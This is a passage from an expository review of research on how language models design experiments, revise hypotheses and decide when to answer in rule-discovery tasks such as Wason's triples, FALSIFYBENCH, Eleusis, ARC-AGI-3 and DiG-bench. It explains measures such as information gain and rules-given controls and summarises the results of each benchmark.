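This method needs a complete list of hypotheses, but a task like Wason's has infinitely many, so Banatt and colleagues used a sample. For their 2024 test WILT, they generated 2,000 functions at random, including orderings, equalities and arithmetic relations. After each trial, they crossed off the functions that disagreed with the result.

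The counts showed differences between the models that can't be seen in the final scores. DeepSeek-v2-chat eliminated many functions in its first few trials but then stalled, and it had not eliminated the whole sample after 30 trials. GPT-4o-mini started more slowly but eliminated more in the end. Models wasted some trials by repeating earlier ones. WILT's rules always give the same answer to the same triple, so a repeated trial gives no new information, but DeepSeek-v2.5 repeated about 10 of its 27 trials per rule.

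Eliminating functions did not guarantee a correct answer, since the model also had to infer the rule and had only one guess. Mistral Large 2 repeated nearly three trials per rule and still found 11 of the 50 rules, as many as ChatGPT-4o, which repeated fewer than one per rule. A random sample also gives absurd rules the same weight as sensible ones, so a trial that removes a hundred rules nobody would propose scores higher than one that removes the only serious rival.

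*ECHO* (2026), a method for training models to ask better questions, uses two related measures: the share of questions that eliminate no candidates, and the fraction of candidates that a yes-or-no question should eliminate on average. If the answer would be "yes" for a share *p* of equally likely candidates, the second measure is 2p(1 − p), which is highest when *p* is one half. On the nexiom machine, testing one object eliminates 43% of the hypotheses on average, and testing two eliminates 50%.

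If hypotheses are not equally likely, entropy replaces the count. The entropy of a set of probabilities is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it, averaged over the possible outcomes. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applies this measure to experiments in three areas of biology. In one condition, a model picked an experiment itself. In others, a procedure used a model's stated probabilities to calculate which experiment had the highest expected gain. The two best procedures obtained about 2.5 times as much information as the best model that picked for itself.

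The advantage was smaller when measured by progress towards the truth. One of the two procedures needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice to reach a given level of belief in the correct conclusion, but it did only slightly better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 choosing experiments directly. Entropy also falls when a model becomes confident in a wrong conclusion, so a large information gain does not by itself show that an experiment helped.

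### When a positive test can refute a hypothesis

Psychologists have mostly used a coarser measure that requires knowing only the player's current hypothesis. They compare the number of positive tests, which the player expects to fit the rule, with the number of negative tests, which the player expects not to fit. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) showed that which kind is more useful depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule.

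In the table below, the player's hypothesis is always "numbers that increase by two".

| The hypothesis is | Example of a true rule | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| too narrow | increasing numbers | no | yes: 2, 4, 7 fits |
| too broad | consecutive even numbers | yes: 1, 3, 5 does not fit | no |
| overlapping | three even numbers | yes: 1, 3, 5 does not fit | yes: 4, 6, 2 fits |
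| disjoint | decreasing numbers | yes, every time | yes: 6, 4, 2 fits |
| equal to the rule | numbers that increase by two | no | no |

The disjoint case cannot occur at the start of Wason's task, because the player already knows one triple that fits the rule. When the hypothesis is correct, every result agrees with it.

Wason's task belongs in the first row, where positive tests cannot refute the hypothesis. When the hypothesis is too broad, negative tests cannot refute it. For example, if the rule is "even numbers increasing by two" and the hypothesis is "numbers increasing by two", a player who only tests triples that do not increase by two will never find out that the numbers must be even. Klayman and Ha therefore distinguish testing cases that one expects not to fit from testing cases that are likely to prove one wrong. These are the same in Wason's task but not in general.

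A player usually doesn't know which row of the table applies but can still estimate which kind of test is more likely to refute the hypothesis. Let *h* be the share of all cases that the hypothesis covers and *t* the share that the true rule covers. If z⁺ is the probability that a positive test refutes the hypothesis and z⁻ is the probability that a negative test does, then

z⁺ = 1 − t/h + z⁻ × (1 − h)/h

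If the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the true rule, so that *h* = *t*, then z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − t)/t. Positive tests are therefore more likely than negative ones to refute the hypothesis when the true rule covers less than half of all cases.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 cases fit the true rule. The hypothesis also picks out 100 cases, but only 60 of them fit the rule, so it wrongly includes 40 cases and misses another 40. A positive test, drawn from the 100 cases the hypothesis picks out, has a 40% chance of finding an error, while a negative test, drawn from the other 900, has about a 4% chance. The two kinds of error are equally common, but the missed cases are scattered through a much larger group. Klayman and Ha compare searching for them to looking for people with a rare disease among those with no known risk factors.

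They argue that real investigations usually concern such minorities, so testing cases that should fit the hypothesis is often a sensible default. Even Wason's rule covers only about a sixth of all triples. Positive tests fail there because the students' hypotheses covered far fewer triples than the rule, which violates the assumption that *h* = *t*. The choice of test also depends on which mistakes matter most. An employer who mainly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people should check the applicants who seem competent, which is a positive test.

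### Word categories instead of numbers

In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi used this analysis to build games in which negative tests should help. The rules come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree of categories. The hidden rule is a broad category, such as "animal", and the three starting words come from a narrower one inside it, such as "vertebrate". A player who sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis" will probably guess something narrower than "animal", and only testing words outside that guess can show that it is too narrow.

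The 100 games covered five broad categories: animals, artifacts (man-made objects), body parts, food and plants. On each of up to 20 turns, the model could test three new words or guess the rule. With each test it stated its current hypothesis and its reasons. A separate copy of the same model acted as the judge and answered "conform" only if all three words fit the rule. A wrong guess did not end the game.

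In one game, the rule was "body part" and the starting words were "thermoreceptor", "lateral line" and "third eye". GPT-5.2-Chat first tested other sensory organs. On its sixth turn it tried "heart", "kidney" and "lung", which would not have fit the rule if its hypothesis about sensory perception had been right. They did fit, and it guessed the rule on the next turn.

Twelve models played all 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% and GPT-OSS-120B won 68%. Among models that answer without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 did best with 41%. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, with GPT-5-Nano winning 12% and Qwen3.5-9B winning 21%. All twelve models predate the GPT-6 generation.

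Bertolazzi and colleagues use "confirmation bias" to mean the share of a model's tests that were positive. It was 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and between 66% and 82% for the models without extended reasoning. Across the twelve models, those with a higher share of positive tests tended to have a lower success rate (the rank correlation was −0.78, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings).

A statistical model of all 1,200 games gave a similar result after allowing for differences between the language models. It predicts that a typical language model would win about 71% of games if a quarter of its tests were positive, and about 24% if three quarters were. Errors by the judge made no clear difference.

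### Hypotheses that drift away from the rule

Because the models stated a hypothesis with each test, Bertolazzi and colleagues could also check how often negative tests were the right choice. They had GPT-5-Mini compare every hypothesis with the true rule. For almost every model, the hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of the test turns, as the design intended. The share of tests that refuted the current hypothesis ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B, and it was lower for models that ran more positive tests.

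A test can be useful without refuting the current hypothesis. In the body-part game, GPT-5.2-Chat tested "retina", "cochlea" and "neuron", and the judge said none conformed. This did not refute its hypothesis about sensory structures, but it ruled out "anything found in a living body". The test added nothing to the refutation count, though it would have earned some credit under an information-gain score.

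Failed games also contained more hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the rule. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the share of turns with such hypotheses was 27 percentage points higher in failed games than in successful ones. Some of these hypotheses were about spelling or sound, such as "all items start with the letter a". A keyword search found at least one hypothesis about spelling or sound in 92% of GPT-5.2-Chat's failed games and 98% of GLM-5's. The weakest models showed no significant difference between failed and successful games.

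In one failed game, the rule was "artifact" and the starting words were "relay", "primary coil" and "solenoid". By turn 11, GPT-5.2-Chat had guessed "man-made components of engineered systems", which the judge rejected because it was close but too narrow. The model then tested "chair", "car" and "computer", and learned that all three conformed. This was strong evidence that the rule covered man-made objects in general, but the model had chosen the words to test whether the rule was "contains the letter o". It guessed that rule next, although neither "chair" nor "car" contains an o. It later guessed "non-living things" and "countable nouns", and ran out of turns.

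### What the correlation can support

*FALSIFYBENCH* describes negative testing as the "primary driver of success". The correlation is strong, but the games can only show that negative tests help when the starting examples suggest a rule that is too narrow. If the starting hypotheses were too broad, positive tests would help, and the same models might rank differently.

With only twelve models, the correlation may also reflect general ability, because a more capable model is likely to choose better tests and draw better conclusions from the results. GPT-OSS-20B used slightly fewer positive tests than GPT-5.2-Chat and refuted its hypotheses more often, yet it won fewer games.

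Comparing games played by the same model avoids some of this problem. Half of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive in the games it lost, compared with a fifth in the games it won. But the causation could run the other way, because a model already stuck may start testing hunches about spelling. Some games were also harder than others. Most models won no more than 30% of the artifact games, where positive testing was also most common, and the statistical model did not include game category as a factor.

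The failed artifact game shows that negative tests are not enough to find the rule. Nine of GPT-5.2-Chat's 14 tests there were labelled negative, and the results contained good evidence for the rule. The game also raises a doubt about the labels, which came from the same model that acted as judge. The test of "chair", "car" and "computer" was labelled negative, yet GPT-5.2-Chat treated all three words as containing an o in its next message. Human annotators checked a sample of the judge's answers but not these labels.

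### Telling models to test differently

A better way to find out whether positive testing causes failure is to change how a model tests and see whether it succeeds more often. Jhaveri and colleagues did this with their number triples, using 80 games made from 20 starting triples with four possible rules each. For instance, the triple −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3".

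The researchers measured confirmation-seeking without relying on what a model said it intended. A language model translated each guessed rule into a short program, which checked whether the next triple fit the rule (a positive test) or not (a negative test). The score is Wason's ratio of negative to positive tests, counted until the first correct guess or the end of the game. Human checkers agreed with this classification in 197 of 200 cases. With Wason's instructions, every model scored below 1, meaning it used more positive tests than negative ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.66, or about two negative tests for every three positive ones. Qwen3-32B with reasoning scored 0.14, or about one for every seven.

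Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two sets of instructions that had helped people. In "Think-in-Opposites", the model is told to pick a feature of an example, construct a triple with the opposite feature and see whether it still fits the rule. In "Dual-Goal", triples that fit the rule are called "DAX" and all others "MED", and the model must find both rules. Klayman and Ha discuss an earlier experiment in which people given these labels solved Wason's task more often, while using even fewer negative tests than usual. The participants treated MED as a second rule and ran positive tests of it.

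The next table shows the average results for the six models that reasoned before answering and for the five that did not. Three sizes of Qwen3 appear in both groups because each was tested with reasoning on and with it off.

| Instructions | Success, with reasoning | Negative-to-positive ratio | Success, without reasoning | Negative-to-positive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wason's | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
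| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |

According to the paper's summary, the instructions raised success from 42% to 56% on average, but these figures match only the models with reasoning. The other models gained 6 points from one set of instructions and lost 6 from the other. They had limited ability to discover rules by experiment in any case. GPT-4o won nine of its 80 games under Wason's instructions, all with the guess it made before its first test.

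The instructions did cause the improvement in the reasoning models, but the increase in negative tests cannot fully explain it. Models without reasoning had a higher ratio to begin with and won less than half as often. Switching reasoning on in Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Dual-Goal raised the ratio much more than Think-in-Opposites did, but the two led to almost the same success rate. The instructions may also have led models to consider a wider range of rules.

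In another experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a fixed list of 12 possible rules, told them that all the rules were equally likely and allowed four tests. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, but success stayed at 79% for one and rose from 77% to 79% for the other. The smallest model improved from 69% to 78%. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy for the strategy to matter much. Another possible reason is that negative tests can have low information gain. Four yes-or-no answers can separate at most 16 rules, so a model has to split the list of 12 almost evenly each time, which a negative test does not necessarily do.

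### Training models to test differently

Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to follow the new strategy without being told to. They recorded the tests a model proposed under the Think-in-Opposites instructions, then trained a model to produce the same tests when its prompt contained only Wason's instructions. For comparison, they trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on tests the larger Qwen3-32B had proposed under Wason's instructions. The table gives results on rules that were not used in training.

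| Model | Trained on | Success | Negative-to-positive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no extra training | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | its own tests, Think-in-Opposites | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B's tests, Wason's instructions | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B's tests, Think-in-Opposites | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | no extra training | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | its own tests, Think-in-Opposites | 64% | 0.33 |

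Imitating the larger model's ordinary tests raised Qwen3-8B's success by 23 points, although the change in its ratio was small enough to be due to chance. So the larger model's tests were better in ways that the ratio does not capture. Tests from the new Think-in-Opposites strategy raised success by another 15 points.

The training carried over to some extent. On a puzzle like the nexiom machine, with up to eight objects, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 57% to 77%. Putting Think-in-Opposites instructions in the untrained model's prompt worked better, with a success rate of 86%. The trained versions of Qwen3-8B improved by only 2 to 6 points, which could be chance.

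In a test of mathematical self-correction, models had up to five more attempts at a competition problem after a wrong answer. The trained Qwen3-8B solved 60% of the problems in one set and 40% in another, compared with 33% and 30% for the untrained model. Qwen3-32B showed no significant gain. Jhaveri and colleagues see the 8B model's gains as evidence that it had become more likely to abandon a wrong idea. But its training also included thousands of examples of reasoning in long exchanges, which might have helped regardless of the strategy. The experiment did not include a copy trained on its own tests under Wason's instructions, which would have shown how much the strategy contributed.

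## How models revise a hypothesis and decide when to answer

A good experiment helps only if the model then revises its hypothesis correctly. In an escape-room puzzle by He and colleagues, the player needs a three-digit code to open the door of an art gallery. A hint gives the colour of painting that matters. Suppose the colour is blue, and the gallery has three blue paintings: one watercolour and two oils. The player's first hypothesis is that the code is the number of blue paintings, so the player enters 003. All three digits are marked wrong. The player can now drop the hypothesis or repair it by supposing that each digit counts a different type of blue painting. If the digits count watercolours, oils and acrylics in that order, 120 opens the door. The colour changes after every three wrong codes, which penalises guessing.

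Researchers usually judge such revisions against Bayesian updating, and Geng and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with it. A hypothesis that ruled out the observed result drops to zero probability, and the others rise or fall according to how strongly they predicted it.

### A language model inside a Bayesian procedure

Most rule-discovery tests have no complete list of hypotheses to update, so Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, used a language model to propose and revise a small pool of rules written in English. After each experiment, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the rules that fit the results worst and left the others unchanged. A second model turned each rule into code so that their program could check it against every result so far. The program then gave more weight to short rules that fit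 well and dropped the unlikely ones.

One test used a version of Zendo, a game in which players build scenes to discover a hidden rule. Each player saw one scene that fit the rule, ran seven experiments and then judged eight new scenes. Half of the new scenes fit the rule, so random guessing would get four right on average.

| Player | Average score out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Bayesian procedure with strict rules | 6.55 |
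| Strict rules proposed from all results at once, then refined | 6.18 |
| Bayesian procedure with fuzzy rules | 5.35 |
| People | 5.26 |
| Language model playing alone | 4.60 |

A single contradiction eliminates a strict rule, which allows no exceptions, but only makes a fuzzy rule less likely, because a fuzzy rule holds only most of the time. Strict rules scored best, but fuzzy rules fitted the human data much better, explaining 57% of the variation in people's accuracy across ten hidden rules and two types of scene, compared with 10% for strict rules. The fit also depended on updating after every result. The figure fell to 5% when the program considered all the results at once.

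People who keep a hypothesis after one contradiction may be allowing for exceptions rather than ignoring the evidence. This is sensible in everyday life, where few rules are exact, but it loses points in a game whose rules have no exceptions.

The language model was much better at proposing and rewriting rules than at choosing experiments. The strict version of the procedure scored 4.72 when the model chose the scenes itself, worse than the 5.84 it scored with random scenes. Reaching the 6.55 in the table required the program to calculate which of the proposed scenes had the highest expected information gain.

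### How models revise on their own

RULEARN, a test by He and colleagues, was used to study how models revise a hypothesis without a Bayesian program. It has 300 puzzles: 100 art galleries, 100 Reactors and 100 sets of equations with unknown coefficients. An ordinary agent reasoned about its history and picked the next action. The IDEA agent also had to write down a hypothesis and a plan, and could revise both after any result. With GPT-4o, the ordinary agent solved 43% of the puzzles and the IDEA agent solved 50%. Fifty people followed the same procedure as the IDEA agent on three puzzles each and solved 63%.

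Only about 10% of the people's first hypotheses were correct, compared with about 30% of GPT-4o's. But about 40% of the people's revisions improved on the previous hypothesis, while fewer than 20% of the models' revisions did. The people also kept solving puzzles late in the 15 steps allowed, whereas the models found 89% of their solutions in the first ten. Three of the researchers graded the hypotheses, so these percentages depend on their judgement.

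Models also fail for reasons other than poor revision. GPT-4o solved only 30% of the Reactor puzzles even when He and colleagues told it the rule, while people solved 68% without being told.

### Errors in 160 replays

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* follows hypotheses through much longer runs, using 160 replays of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 playing games without instructions. Both models did very badly: GPT-5.5 officially scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Coding agents compared the written reasoning in each run with a correct strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings.

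The most common error was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. By step 4 of the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified an action that rotated a container, and by step 6 it had observed another action pour paint. It never combined these facts into the solution, which was to rotate the container and then pour the paint to copy a target picture.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted actions testing that idea.

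In other runs, an early success strengthened a wrong hypothesis. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions while working from the false hypothesis that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real mechanism, which involved matching shapes and pushing. Opus 4.7 adapted its false idea into "click each target to fill it" and never recovered. Clearing the first level was weak evidence for the teleport hypothesis, because the level was easy enough to clear with a wrong theory.

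Opus 4.7 tended to fail by settling quickly on a theory and acting on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but tended to fail because it did not commit to them. For example, in a game built on mirrored movement, it described the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

ARC Prize did not publish how often each kind of error occurred, so the replays are better evidence that these errors happen than of how common they are. Some of the errors may also come from forgetting, since the standard harness did not keep a model's private reasoning from one action to the next. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the effect of keeping that reasoning and summarising long conversations.

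ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry notes forward and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning. Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role, because even the lower score is far above anything GPT-5.5 achieved.

The harness may have caused some of the errors in the 160 replays, but the dispute leaves open how many. Forgetting could explain why GPT-5.5 kept dropping good ideas, but it is a less natural explanation for Opus 4.7's false belief about clicking, which lasted from one level to the next. To find out, someone would have to rerun both models on the same games with their reasoning preserved and count the errors again.

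### When the rule changes

A correct hypothesis can also become wrong if the hidden rule changes. In AdaExploreBench, Wang, Lai and colleagues changed the rule partway through each of 256 series of cases. The rule depends on a few of the measurements listed in each case. When it changes, one of these measurements stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third reverses its effect, so that a high value that used to call for stronger action now calls for weaker action. The model has to notice the change from its scores or its own tests.

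Six of the eight models had learned enough before the change that their accuracy could fall after it. It fell by an average of 26.9 percentage points in the first batch of cases after the change. In the last two batches, all six models were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

The models reported which measurements mattered, and in which direction, just before the rule changed and again at the end. The two reports were identical in 36% of the runs where they could be compared, and in 66% of such runs for GPT-6 Luna. Models were more likely to identify that one measurement had been replaced than that another's direction had reversed. They identified only the replacement in 18% of runs and only the reversal in 4%.

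When Wang, Lai and colleagues removed the rule change, average accuracy rose by 6.2 points, a smaller gain than from keeping finished cases in view. Extra tests in general did not help, but repeating an old test is the most direct way to check whether a rule has changed. Most of the models recognised more of the change in runs where they repeated more of their old tests. This correlation may not be causal, since a model may repeat tests because it has already found signs of a change.

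*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a program around the model, rather than the model itself, to revise hypotheses. The program stores each hypothesis as a claim that an action will have a certain effect under certain conditions. A new claim may prompt an experiment, but it cannot guide the agent's plans until separate tests in later episodes have supported it. When a counterexample appears, the program narrows the claim to the conditions where it still holds. If repeated counterexamples leave the claim with no support, the program retires it.

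They tested the system with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in a world of two rooms and a locked door. Each run had 40 episodes, and after the twentieth, a different key opened the door. The next table gives success rates before and after that change. WorldEvolver is an earlier system that updates its stored knowledge when a prediction fails.

| Version of the task | WorldEvolver, before | WorldEvolver, after | EvoBelief, before | EvoBelief, after |
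|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty | 0% | 0% | 62% | 95% |
| Door needs a second, empty-handed action | 7% | 17% | 78% | 82% |
| Easier control version | 20% | 27% | 83% | 78% |

The success rate in the first row rose after the switch because the agent had spent many of the early episodes on experiments. Without experiments, or without the rules learned from them, the system did no better than Haiku's initial expectations allowed. These results show that explicit rules for keeping and discarding hypotheses can work. They are weaker evidence of how well Haiku revises its own beliefs, because the program did most of the revising in a format designed for this kind of world.

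### The price of a guess in Eleusis

A player who revises well still has to decide when to stop testing. In Louapre's 2026 version of the card game Eleusis, published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that decision affects the score. The model holds 12 cards and plays one per turn, and the game accepts or rejects the card under a secret rule, such as "only red cards" or "alternate between odd and even ranks". On each turn the model also states its best hypothesis and its confidence in it from 0 to 10, and may make a formal guess. A program checks the guess by simulating further play, so the guess doesn't have to match the rule's wording.

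A round lasts up to 30 turns. Every turn of delay costs one point and every wrong guess costs two, and the round ends if the score reaches zero. Suppose a model thinks the rule is "only red cards" and could play one more card to make sure. If the rule is right, guessing now saves a point. If it is wrong, guessing now costs two. With *p* as the probability that the rule is right, the expected gain from guessing now is

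p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2

Guessing now scores better on average than waiting for another card when *p*, the model's confidence in its rule, is above two thirds. At 80% confidence, guessing gains an average of 0.4 points over waiting, and at 50% it loses 0.5. This calculation assumes that the extra card would expose a wrong rule. If the card is unlikely to do that, waiting is worth less and the model should guess at a lower confidence.

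Louapre tested 15 model configurations on 26 rules, with three rounds per rule. All the models predate the GPT-6 generation. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score, 17.3 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0 and the open model Kimi K2 with 16.2. GPT-5.2 Pro found the rule in 97% of its rounds, more than any other model, but came fifth on average score because it waited so long to guess. The next table shows how many points per round four models lost because of their habits.

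| Model | Lost to wrong guesses | Lost by waiting with the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | about 2 | about 2 |

Most of the other models guessed too early, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 most of all. Once they had the right rule, they waited at most about one turn to answer, but they lost more points to wrong guesses.

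The cause was mostly poor calibration, meaning that the models' stated confidence didn't match their actual accuracy. When models reported 80% confidence, their accuracy was often only about 20%. A guess gains 0.4 points on average at 80% accuracy but loses 1.4 at 20%. Most models partly compensated by rarely guessing when their stated confidence was below 8.

GPT-5.2 Pro was the best calibrated, though its caution may have made its calibration look better than it was. The calibration figures are calculated per turn rather than per round. A model that guesses as soon as it has the right rule adds only one correct turn to its record, because the round then ends. GPT-5.2 Pro added several each time it had the right rule but waited to guess. Counting each hypothesis once would make the comparison fairer.

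### Answering against a stated belief

Models sometimes answer right after writing that they don't know, so overconfidence can't explain every early answer. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three small open models that can read images. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The model lifts cups 1 and 3, doesn't find it, and writes that cups 2 and 4 are still possible. It should lift another cup, but it often names one instead.

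Each task has a hidden answer and known rules, so a program can list every answer the evidence still allows. Sin and colleagues looked at turns where the evidence was insufficient and the model's own statement listed several possible answers. Although instructed to wait until the evidence identified the answer, the models answered on 3% to 68% of those turns, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

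The researchers compared several remedies on three task sets. The changes below are relative to the untrained models and averaged over the three models and three task sets.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Writing down the possible answers before each action | +3.8 |
| Training with a reward for correct final answers | −1.0 or −5.1, depending on the method |
| Training that also rewards stated beliefs a second model judges to be true | +7.9 |
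| Training with a reward for actions that suit the evidence | +17.1 |

Rewarding models for correct final answers also rewards lucky guesses. The most successful remedy instead scores each action against the exact list of answers still possible. With two cups left, naming one scores about −7 even if the guess is right, while lifting another scores about 0. After this training, the models answered on at most 2.2% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and they had themselves stated several possible answers.

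Sin and colleagues also tried a check in the harness that prompted the model to reconsider its first answer. This raised the untrained models' accuracy by 6 to 11 points on simulated household tasks, but made little difference on the other two sets. The harness had no way to determine whether the evidence was sufficient, and the models often repeated their answer.

The training taught the models to wait before answering, but it did not improve their reasoning about what they saw. With the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than before, and their actions were no more informative. In Minesweeper, where their moves rarely revealed enough to determine the answer, they often never answered. The method also needs a program that can list every possible answer, which is impossible for a task like Wason's. The largest model in the experiment had about 8 billion parameters,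 so the results don't show whether frontier models answer against their stated beliefs as often.

### What written reasoning shows about belief

Many of these findings rest on what a model wrote about its hypothesis. Such a statement can at least be compared with the evidence. In one Eleusis round, the true rule was that ranks come in pairs, with each pair different from the last. The accepted cards were

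6♠ 6♦ 9♠ 9♦ 7♠ 7♦ 9♠

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that ranks must match in pairs, that spades and diamonds must alternate, and that each rank can appear only twice. Only the first condition was correct. The second fit all the accepted cards, but Haiku could have tested it by playing the nine of hearts next. The game had already ruled out the third by accepting three nines. The final score would not show that Haiku had found most of the rule and then added conditions to it.

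It is hard to tell whether a written belief guides what the model does. When a model writes "cups 2, 4" and then names cup 4, it may have ignored its statement, or it may have decided that a guess was good enough. Stated confidence is also ambiguous. With low reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash made a formal guess on only a third of the turns where it reported a confidence of 9 out of 10. A model that believed it had a 90% chance of being right would gain by guessing every time, so the reported number may not mean what the instructions said it should.

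Asking a model for its reasoning can also change the behaviour under study. Qwen3.5-4B, one of the models in the cup experiment, gained 11.6 points on one set of tasks just from having to list the possible answers. ARC Prize's normal runs of GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning, so ARC Prize analysed runs in a separate mode designed to draw out explanations. The errors in those explanations may not be the ones that produced the official score.

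Rewarding accurate statements does not guarantee that a model will act on them. Sin and colleagues trained one model with a reward for its stated belief alone. Its accuracy stayed the same on one set of tasks and fell on the other two. A more direct test would be to edit the statement before the model acts, for instance changing "cups 2, 4" to "cup 4", and see whether the action changes too.

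## Separating finding the rule from reading the screen and applying the rule

A model that loses a rule-discovery game may have misread the screen, failed to find the rule, or found the rule but failed to apply it. The score can be the same in each case. GPT-4o, for example, failed most of the Reactor puzzles even when it knew the rule, so better experiments alone could not have raised its score much.

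A simple formula helps to separate these failures. Let *r* be the probability that a model reads the environment correctly, *f* the probability that it then finds the rule, and *a* the probability that it can then apply the rule. If winning requires all of these,

P(win) = r × f × a

A model that reads the screen perfectly and wins 10% of its games may find the rule in a tenth of them and always apply it well, or find the rule in every game and apply it well in only a tenth.

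To tell these cases apart, the researcher can run the same games again with the rule written in the prompt, which is called a rules-given control. This sets *f* to 1, so the win rate becomes *r* × *a*. A model that only had trouble finding the rule now wins every game, while a model that couldn't apply it still wins 10%. The researcher can also keep the rule hidden and change the observation format, for example from an image to labelled text. If the score changes a lot, reading was part of the difficulty. These conclusions depend on nothing else changing along with the rule or the format, which is rarely quite true.

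### Seventy games written as short strings

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 shows each game as a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours, so a low score may partly reflect poor vision. Battleday and colleagues wanted to avoid this problem in DiG-bench, which they released in August 2026. They present each of its 70 handmade games as a short string of characters, usually on a single line, because language models handle text best.

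The player chooses from a few actions, each a single character, and sees how the string changes. A game has between 1 and 16 levels, and the player loses a life after running out of steps on a level. Both the rules and the goal are hidden. For example, in one game lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them.

Many DiG-bench games include a sandbox called creative mode, where experiments don't use up the level's steps. The sandbox usually starts from a different position from the level, so the player can't work out a solution there and copy it. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, DiG-bench does not penalise exploration within the step limit.

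The game P-21 shows how the sandbox can help. By the end of level 2, the player has learned that carrying an `n` and activating it with `.` builds a bridge. Level 3 has a triple barrier, `vvv`, which the bridge is too short to cross. Battleday and colleagues describe a player who went into creative mode and discovered that standing on a `~` triples the effect. By then the real level could no longer be won, so the player let the remaining steps run out and restarted it. The player then carried the `~` to the barrier, stood on it, activated the `n`, and crossed the longer bridge to the goal, `g`.

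A model could fail this level in several ways. It might never try standing on the `~`, or it might see the tripling effect without connecting it to the barrier. It might also understand both but spend its remaining steps on a position it could no longer win.

Battleday and colleagues sorted the games into seven tiers by how hard they were for models. At least one person beat each game on the first attempt. In the basic harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, the most of the eight models, and the small Qwen 3.6 27B won one. Agents with extra tools did no better where they could be compared directly. Only Opus 5 and Anthropic's Fable 5 won any games in the hardest tier, at a rate of about 20% (Clark 2026, *Import AI 469*). The runs ended in August 2026 and did not include GPT-6 models.

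### Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rules in its prompt

To find out how much of the difficulty came from discovering the rules, Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, a concise description of each game's rules. The description covered how the game worked and how to win, but contained no strategies or sequences of moves. Gemini won 18 of the 70 games without the rules and 69 with them.

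It also almost stopped using creative mode, as expected when a player has little left to discover. In the one game it still lost, it cleared seven of the eight levels, compared with two without the rules.

In the formula above, *r* × *a* is 69/70 and *r* × *f* × *a* is 18/70, so *f* is 18/69, or about 26%. On this estimate, Gemini could read and play nearly all the games but discovered enough of the rules to win only about a quarter of them.

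Most of the DiG-bench results come from a single run of each model on each game, but that matters little here. The usual 95% margin of error on 18 wins out of 70 is about seven games either way, far less than the difference of 51. Battleday and colleagues counted a game as won by Gemini if it won any run, so its count may be slightly too high. Single runs are a bigger problem when comparing models of similar strength, especially in the two hardest tiers, which together contain only 20 games.

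Battleday and colleagues ran this control only on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 5 lost 20 games, probably also because it failed to find the rules, since a weaker model could play nearly all the games once it knew them. Giving Opus 5 the rules would test this directly.

### Path puzzles and the rule card

In *WITNESS*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the control to several models and added a useful comparison. Their games are modelled on *The Witness*, a 2016 video game in which the player draws a path through a grid from a start to a goal. A hidden rule determines which paths are valid. One rule in the original game, for instance, requires the path to separate squares of different colours.

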